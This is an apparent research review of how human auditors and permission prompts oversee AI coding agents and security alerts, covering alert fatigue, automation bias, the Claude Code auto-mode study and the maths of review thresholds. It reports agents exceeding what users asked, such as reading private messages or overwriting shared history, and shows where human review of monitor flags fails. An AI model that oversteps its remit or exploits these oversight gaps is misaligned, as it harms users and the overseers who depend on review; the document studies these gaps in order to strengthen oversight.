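Responding to alarms only as often as they are right is a poor strategy when nobody can check whether a particular alarm is true. Suppose an alarm is right 25% of the time, and a person responds to a random 25% of alarms. They respond to only a quarter of the true alarms and make the right choice 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch every danger that triggers one. The better choice between these two depends on how much worse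 a miss is than an unnecessary response. Giving the analyst evidence to check is often better than either.

Analysts who mostly see false alarms may also get too little practice at recognising attacks. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on alerts that were 52% threats and another on alerts that were 12% threats. When both groups then judged a set with 32% threats, the group that had trained on more threats caught more of them and mistook fewer harmless alerts for threats. None of the four causes of fatigue would explain that difference, and training examples might help more than rest.

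Evidence for habituation over longer periods comes from ordinary computer users. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed warnings about phone app permissions. The decline was much smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

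In a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept an automated reminder about a patient's care for each additional reminder they received during a visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. Removing repeats therefore looks more promising than replacing an alert just because it is old.

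Both studies concern warnings that interrupt another task. These warnings are more like the permission prompts of AI coding agents, which the next section covers, than the alerts in an analyst's queue, because reading alerts is the analyst's job.

### Do analysts themselves see false alarms as the problem?

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 people from security operations centres, ten of them managers. Fifteen said false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint, from 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers who discussed the subject, was poor visibility, meaning that staff didn't know which devices were on the network or how they were connected.

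The apparent conflict with Alahmadi and colleagues comes partly from different definitions of "false positive". A practitioner who uses the term only for a malfunctioning rule can say that false positives are rare while receiving thousands of benign triggers. Poor visibility also makes harmless alerts slower to resolve. For example, one analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a burst of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool another team had installed without telling anyone.

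All the participants in Kokulu and colleagues' study of security operations centres adjusted their rules by hand when they encountered false alerts. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks. His centre may have had a tolerable number of false positives because staff kept making this tradeoff. The interviews did not measure how many attacks the centres missed.

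Air traffic control provides stronger evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alarms after too many false ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers about possible collisions. False alerts made up 45% of the total. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

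Those controllers had a radar picture that let them judge the danger for themselves, and more than half of their alerts were true. An analyst is in a much worse position when nearly all alerts are harmless and each comes with only a one-sentence description. The study does show that people can receive a large share of false alarms without missing real ones, if they can quickly tell the two apart.

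Industry surveys often give a more alarming picture. In slides presenting their research, Yang and colleagues cite one that found 51% of 2,303 security staff felt their team was overwhelmed. Many of these surveys are commissioned by companies that sell products for reducing alerts, which have an interest in the results. Even with a neutral sponsor and a representative sample, knowing that staff felt overwhelmed wouldn't show how many attacks they missed, or whether the cause was false alarms, understaffing or bad software. Such percentages are weak evidence about analysts' performance, although they may reflect morale.

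### Target and Capita

In 2013, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on media coverage and outside experts' analyses, describes several missed warnings. On 30 November, the attackers began installing software to move stolen data out of the network. A detection tool from FireEye raised an urgent alert at each installation, and antivirus software had already detected suspicious behaviour on the same server. Data began to leave on 2 December. Target's officials said they didn't know about the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

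Alahmadi and colleagues write that Target's security centre in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. People often cite this case as an example of alert fatigue, but habituation in Bangalore can't explain the failure. Staff in Minneapolis may have distrusted the new tool, had too much other work, or been unsure who should act. Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown.

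Some evidence suggests that false alarms lead analysts to distrust their tools. Target's security team had turned off a function that would have automatically deleted the malicious software. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a DataBreaches.net post, quotes a Reuters report in which experts said that most of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known for blocking harmless data. The post adds that staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, ignored almost 60,000 alerts during a breach because they took them for false positives. But staff can distrust a tool's automatic deletion without ignoring its alerts, and turning deletion off gives them more reason to make sure that a person reads each urgent alert.

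On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automatic action. But Capita, which has admitted liability, didn't isolate the device for 58 hours, and the attacker used that time to exploit its systems.

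Capita's own target for responding to such an alert was one hour. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) dates Capita's failure to respond properly to alerts from September 2022, because the company had consistently missed its response targets since at least then. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*, a law firm's summary, adds that the security operations centre often had one analyst per shift. The ICO thought isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the data theft and the ransomware attack that followed.

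Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* reports that staff did not classify and escalate the alert appropriately. One tired analyst can't account for the whole 58-hour delay, because it spanned more than four 12-hour shifts and any later shift could have picked up the alert. Months of overload may have affected how staff treated alerts, but the main findings point to a shortage of people and a process that let an urgent case wait. Capita doubled the number of analysts after the attack, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

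An AI developer could learn which of these problems affects its auditors by recording when each flag arrives, when someone opens it, how long they spend on it and why they close it. Flags that nobody opens suggest that auditors are short of time or that the queue assigns flags badly. If auditors quickly close flags from one monitor but not from others, they probably distrust that monitor. If they close all kinds of flags faster and miss harmful actions more often towards the end of a shift, they probably need shorter sessions.

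## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

In the largest of the studies described here, 1,053 people each reviewed an AI agent's requests, which were routine except for one dangerous command, and 13.6% of them stopped it. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. People do better when they expect danger, and security analysts with good evidence do better still. But analysts miss more attacks when a machine has wrongly labeled them harmless.

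### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the study and explains the change of default. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

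Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

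The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or about 14%. With a sample this large, chance would rarely move that figure by more than about two percentage points. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue could explain that fall, but so could differences between the testers. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly, so they may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the dangerous prompt's position at random. Each tester saw only one planted dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether any individual became less careful.

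The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own systems and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own files were at stake might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual, so it isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate how carefully people check agents in practice.

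None of the testers was a dedicated auditor, and each prompt interrupted their coding. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure for people, because it was justifying a decision to stop asking them. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the danger or noticed something odd and approved it anyway.

An earlier test suggests that the classifier didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trial on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It did somewhat worse on real dangers than on the later planted ones, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted. Each of those 52 had been refused by an employee or flagged by a later check, so the set leaves out any action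 that neither caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant. But the planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for, so testers probably had little chance to use that advantage.

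### What a person adds to the classifier

According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped the other 137 of the 143 commands the testers refused, and 110 got past both. These counts can be used to calculate what different combinations of person and classifier would have stopped.

| Who has to object before the command is stopped | Dangerous commands stopped |
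|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |
| Both of them | 137 (13.0%) |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, or 5%. Adding a person would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. If people's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The shortfall suggests that commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one difficult command could account for the whole shortfall.

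The last row matters more for auditors, because many organisations act on a monitor's flag only if the auditor agrees. An auditor who judged as the testers did would dismiss 800 of the monitor's 937 correct detections. Auditors should do much better, since they know a monitor flagged the action and they can read the whole trajectory. Still, an organisation loses far fewer detections if automatic blocks stay in place until someone has a good reason to lift them than if they lapse unless someone confirms them.

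Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This can be good advice despite the study, because a person who has picked out one important change may read it much more carefully than the sixtieth routine prompt, though the study didn't test that.

Records of real use also favour the classifier over manual approval, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work, and the figures don't cover sessions that weren't flagged.

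In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the web pages and files an agent reads.

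### Does approving 97% of prompts mean that nobody reads them?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, which may well be true, but the rate doesn't prove it.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful commands a user catches. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are for harmful commands. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, or 99.9%, which is a higher rate than that of real users. A user who approves 97% refuses 300 prompts, which could include all 10 harmful commands or none of them. To measure the share that a user catches, researchers have to know which commands were harmful, as they did when they planted one.

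The rejected plans also don't show how many of the commands users approved should have been refused. The 39% shows that users push back when they have an opinion about a question. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another method, and changing course is easy before the work has begun.

Many users take steps to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users noticed the warnings but decided that reading them wasn't worth their time.

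Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users may be supervising differently, by watching the general direction of the work instead of judging each step. This works when an agent gradually wanders off the task, but not when it completes a deletion before anyone can react.

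*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of AI agent action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

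Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and people who know more about the risks may just be more aware of their own bad habits. Still, the results don't support the idea that telling reviewers about past incidents is enough to make them careful.

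Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without looking. Wu and colleagues think diffs may help because they give people something concrete to check.

Many approval prompts don't tell users enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and a few cases had both problems. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains, which even a careful user can't learn from the prompt.

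For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that people decide whether to let an agent act based on the action's risk and scope, its fit with the task, and where the agent is running. They warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of either consent or carelessness.

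### Warned players under time pressure

People who expect dangerous commands catch many more of them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats. Although the game warned players about the threats in advance, players still missed about one in three.

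| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a misleading name | 33.4% |
| Reading what the task doesn't need | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed one command, `npm run analyze`, 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Across three threats of this kind, the miss rate was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent out data or ran unknown code. This is discouraging for auditors, because in a long trajectory the evidence may be hundreds of lines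 away from the command it explains.

Many players missed threats, but players also often blocked safe commands. They blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time, and a harmless switch to a company's internal source of packages 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Telling players to be more suspicious would have helped them catch more threats, but they would also have blocked more safe commands. To improve on both counts, they would have needed to understand the commands better or know more about the system the agent was working on. Some commands had no clear answer without knowledge of the system. For example, opening a shell settings file leaks passwords only if the developer keeps them there.

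The game's players missed a third of the threats, far fewer than the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. The prevalence effect predicts a difference in this direction, since a third of the game's commands were threats and the testers met only one in a whole session. But the players also knew what to look for, had no other work to do and had chosen to play, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each of these helped. Miss rates in the game fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run, possibly because players were tired or rushing as the clock ran down.

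### Checking hard and still missing the error

Inattention can't explain every missed error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants were warned that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39%).

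In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required test. The next table shows how far this checking got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop came at the second stage, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have returned to zero. Reviewers have to think of a possible fault before they can test for it. In five cases, people had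 the evidence on the screen but didn't understand it.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't identify unreliable reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are. Time spent is a slightly better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect.

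A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, though only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

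The record of an agent's steps that an auditor reads can itself be persuasive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and shows its user each step. In the first of three studies with 12 participants each, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained their decision by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

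For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not clearly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old display. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. But a developer who judged such a display by how quickly auditors worked, or how much they liked it, could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

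### When a machine has already given its verdict

In the studies so far, people judged the agent's work without a second machine's assessment, but an auditor usually has the monitor's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An auditor makes an error of commission by escalating a harmless action because the monitor scored it 95 out of 100, and an error of omission by overlooking a password theft in step 40 because the monitor's explanation covered only step 12.

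*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention, since someone with several things to watch looks less at the one a machine is already watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A rate measured among doctors therefore can't be assumed to hold for auditors.

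Security analysts are a closer match. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 of them on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst sorted 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group of 52 worked without AI, and a second group of 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent with a short reason. A third group received the emails in an order chosen by the AI, suspicious ones first, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

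The AI had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and supplying plausible reasons for them. Each analyst reviewed one malicious email whose verdict had been changed to "not malicious" and one harmless email whose verdict had been changed to "malicious". Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%.

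| Email | AI's verdict | Judged correctly with the verdict | Judged correctly without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |

The AI's most harmful mistake was calling a malicious email safe. Analysts who saw this mistake missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% among analysts without AI. Wrongly flagging a legitimate email as malicious seemed to do much less harm, but each analyst saw only one such mistake, and the groups were small enough that the true effect could be anywhere from a modest reduction in errors to an increase of about 25 percentage points.

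On emails that the AI had cleared, rightly or wrongly, analysts who saw the verdict caught 54% of the malicious ones and wrongly reported 14% of the harmless ones. Analysts without AI caught 83% and wrongly reported 35%. In the model of suspicion that explained the prevalence effect, the ability to tell malicious from harmless emails barely changed, from about 1.3 standard deviations without AI to 1.2 with it. The threshold for reporting an email rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, which means analysts needed more warning signs before disagreeing with the AI.

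Some of that is reasonable. A fifth of all the emails were malicious, but only a twentieth of those the AI had cleared. If the analysts without AI had set their threshold for flagging emails correctly for the whole queue, the drop from 20% to 5% would have justified raising it by about 1.2 standard deviations. The analysts with AI raised theirs by less than that. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it shows that missing more attacks after the AI clears an email needn't be a bias. It becomes one if people keep trusting the AI when it is less accurate than they believe. An organisation that overstates a monitor's accuracy to its auditors would cause this error.

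The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts got the wrongly cleared email among the last 20, after the suspicious ones, while those without AI got it at a random point. The third group had the same order as the analysts with verdicts but didn't see the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report them for this comparison.

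Microsoft's product closes the emails it clears, and no analyst reads them. Bono, who works for Microsoft, argues that this is right because analysts mostly agree with the AI anyway. By his own figures, an analyst who read the 20 cleared emails in a queue would catch the one malicious email about half the time and raise nearly three false alarms. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the damage one malicious email can do. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the AI had in fact recognised these emails as malicious and their warning signs could be found. The errors an AI really makes are likely to be harder for people to catch too. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier had missed.

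*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine's answers, but can reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A monitor can make checking easy by pointing to the exact line where an agent copied a password. If it instead gives a fluent paragraph about why the agent's actions seem safe, the auditor has a reason to stop reading the record of those actions.

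Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to stay aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into practical questions for hiring software, such as whether the interface offers alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether a person can override the result. Bono's analysts knew the AI's error rate and were free to disagree with it, but they still missed nearly half of its false clearances.

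### Overruling a machine that is right

People also reject correct verdicts. In Bono's trial, analysts dismissed 12% of the emails that the AI had correctly called malicious, all of which the AI would have caught if it had acted alone. The AI's verdicts may still have helped, since analysts without AI missed 18% of the same kind of email. Anthropic's staff made the same kind of mistake when they dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments.

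*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much higher rates among people without a software background. In an online simulation, 113 participants supervised an assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the participant had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 routine actions and left the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, for the participant to decide.

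The model worked as intended, and 70% of the actions it selected had gone too far. Yet participants who reviewed its selections approved 46% of the actions that went too far. Those who judged all 18 actions without a model approved 40%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model's selection gave people more time for each decision, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but they didn't use it to block more.

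Distrust caused by false alarms, a common reason people ignore machines, can hardly explain this result, because only 3 of the 10 prompts were unnecessary. The prompts may have been too neutral, since they described each action in plain language without warning that it exceeded the request. Many participants probably also liked what the assistant was offering. In the second group, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, compared with 30% for a public post about the trip. Approving a helpful extra isn't necessarily a mistake, so the 46% doesn't measure the share of dangers that people miss. But 43% let the assistant read their private messages, which the task didn't require.

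A third group first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and an "ask" rule only stops an action if the person refuses it. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, more than either of the other groups. Setting the rules may have made them feel that some protection was already in place. Yan also recruited part of this group later than the rest, so the participants may have differed from the start.

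## How many flags should people review, and which ones?

Lowering a monitor's threshold lets it catch more harmful actions, but it also gives auditors more to read, and they may then miss more of the harmful actions it flags. So a developer can't choose the best threshold from the monitor's results alone.

Suppose a strict threshold sends auditors 100 flags a week, 6 of them for harmful actions, while a loose one sends 1,000 flags, 9 of them for harmful actions. If auditors recognise 80% of the harmful actions at the lower workload and 40% at the higher one, they catch 4.8 a week with the strict threshold and 3.6 with the loose one. They would catch more with the loose threshold only if they recognised more than 4.8/9, or about 53%, of the harmful actions it flags.

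Their hit rate could easily fall below that. With 500 minutes of review time a week, auditors have five minutes per flag under the strict threshold and 30 seconds under the loose one. The loose threshold also lowers the share of harmful actions in the queue from 6% to 0.9%, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Sorting the queue by score avoids much of this loss. If auditors with 1,000 flags still spend five minutes on each of the 100 with the highest scores, they should catch about the same 4.8 harmful actions, plus any they find among the other 900. The extra flags do harm when they take time away from more suspicious ones, which happens if auditors must clear the whole queue or must answer each flag as it arrives because agents are waiting for approval.

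*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which sending people only selected cases raised the hit rate by about 15% compared with sending them everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The gain might differ at another false-alarm rate. An organisation may not notice that it has exceeded its auditors' capacity, because the auditors keep closing flags. Reid and colleagues warn that such overload can exist long before a specific failure reveals it.

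### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this tradeoff for a coding agent whose risky actions wait for a person's approval. Turan labeled 125 actions by hand: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulated reviewer judged the first *C* flags perfectly. After that, their hit rate fell by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%.

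| Reviews before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Share of actions flagged at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if every action is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Flagging everything was worse than the best threshold in all three cases. But the best threshold still flagged far more actions than the reviewer could read while fresh. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, it flagged 80. The extra flags were worthwhile because even an exhausted reviewer caught 20% of the dangerous actions, while every dangerous action the monitor didn't flag went through.

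The 64% to 72% range doesn't apply to ordinary queues. Turan counted an action as dangerous if it needed approval or should have been blocked. By that definition, 66% of the test set was dangerous, so a good threshold had to flag a large share of actions. If only 10 in a million actions are harmful, flagging two-thirds of all actions would produce almost nothing but false alarms.

The result also depends on the order of the actions. In Turan's formula, later reviews never make earlier ones worse and a tired reviewer is always better than none, so flagging everything would catch the most danger if the riskiest actions came first. It did badly in the simulation because routine actions used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. The finding fits live approval prompts better than overnight review, where software can sort the flags by risk. However, real auditors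 might rush even the first case if they know 999 more are waiting, and the formula leaves this out.

Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and calls for a study of real reviewers. Without data from people, the simulation can't show whether extra review ever makes an organisation less safe, or at what workload. For example, if a reviewer caught half of the dangerous actions no matter how many they had already read, flagging everything would let the fewest through. Anthropic's coding testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but differences between the testers may explain that decline.

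A developer also has to decide what counts as dangerous before choosing a threshold. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. People might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a threshold that suits one policy could give auditors who follow another more flags than they can review.

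### Software that accounts for workload

Researchers have studied a similar problem called "learning to defer", in which software classifies cases but hands a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. Most of these systems treat the person's accuracy as constant, but some newer ones let it change.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether software or a person should handle each case, based on the case itself and how many the person has already handled. It was compared with four earlier systems on four collections of images, with accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between software and person. It beat the best earlier system by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. In a further test, its lead was 5.0 points when the person tired quickly and 0.8 when they stayed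 accurate. Tracking workload is therefore most useful if people tire a lot, and nobody has established that auditors do.

All the people in those tests were simulated, and some fell from above 90% accuracy to below 50% within 80 cases. Real reviewers may decline less. In a study of real radiologists that Zhang and colleagues use as a check, the hit rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If auditors' hit rate in the opening example fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 68%, the loose threshold would catch 6.1 harmful actions and would be the better choice. The drop might be larger over a queue of 1,000 flags than over 100 mammograms. Because the better threshold depends on the size of the drop, a developer should measure it before tightening a threshold to avoid it.

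Turan's simulated reviewer approves too much, but tired people may also raise more false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues' system can use a person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labeled simple pictures and whose accuracy had changed during the session. For these three people, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, although the 0.8-point gain could be chance.

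In simulations based on the same three people, most of the benefit came from knowing how each person's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback on their answers made results at most 0.36 points worse. This is encouraging for AI developers, who rarely get such feedback. If auditors' accuracy falls in a regular way, limiting session length might provide much of the benefit of keeping a detailed record of their mistakes. Feedback was more useful when a person's accuracy departed from its usual pattern. Mou and colleagues also point out that software that stops sending cases to a tired person can't detect when they have recovered, so it should still send some occasionally.

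People also differ in which cases they judge well. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine fraud analysts, each with a limit on how many alerts they could take. Software predicted how likely each analyst was to misjudge each alert, then assigned the alerts to minimize expected cost within those limits. This reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though in one of six scenarios it did not clearly beat random assignment.

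The software learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. At around 50 trajectories a week, Anthropic's researchers would together need more than a year to make that many decisions, and the company would also have to know which ones were right. Small teams of auditors will probably have to use simpler rules.

### Dividing time between queues

A developer with several monitors or several kinds of agent has to divide review time between queues. The best method is to give each extra minute to the queue where it will catch the most additional harm.

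Suppose auditors have 600 minutes a week for two queues, one expected to contain 6 harmful actions and the other 1. They read the most suspicious flags first, so later minutes yield less. If *t* minutes of review catch a share 1 − exp(−*t*/300) of the harmful actions in a queue, the first 300 minutes catch 63% of them and the next 300 only another 23%. In a queue with *H* harmful actions, one more minute catches about

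(*H*/300) × exp(−*t*/300).

At the start, auditors catch 0.02 harmful actions per minute in the first queue and 0.0033 in the second. The first queue remains the better choice until they have spent 300 × ln 6, or about 538 minutes, on it. After that, the two queues are equally good, so auditors should split the remaining 62 minutes equally between them. The first queue gets about 569 minutes and the second about 31, and auditors catch 5.2 harmful actions. If they split all their time evenly, as naive diversification would lead them to do, they catch 4.4.

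The exact number of minutes spent on each queue matters little, since spending all 600 on the first queue also catches about 5.2 harmful actions. Misjudging how many harmful actions each queue contains matters far more. The next table keeps the total at 7 harmful actions but changes how many are in each queue.

| Harmful actions in the first and second queues | Caught with 300 and 300 minutes | Caught with 569 and 31 minutes | Caught with 450 and 150 minutes |
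|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 (as expected) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 and 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
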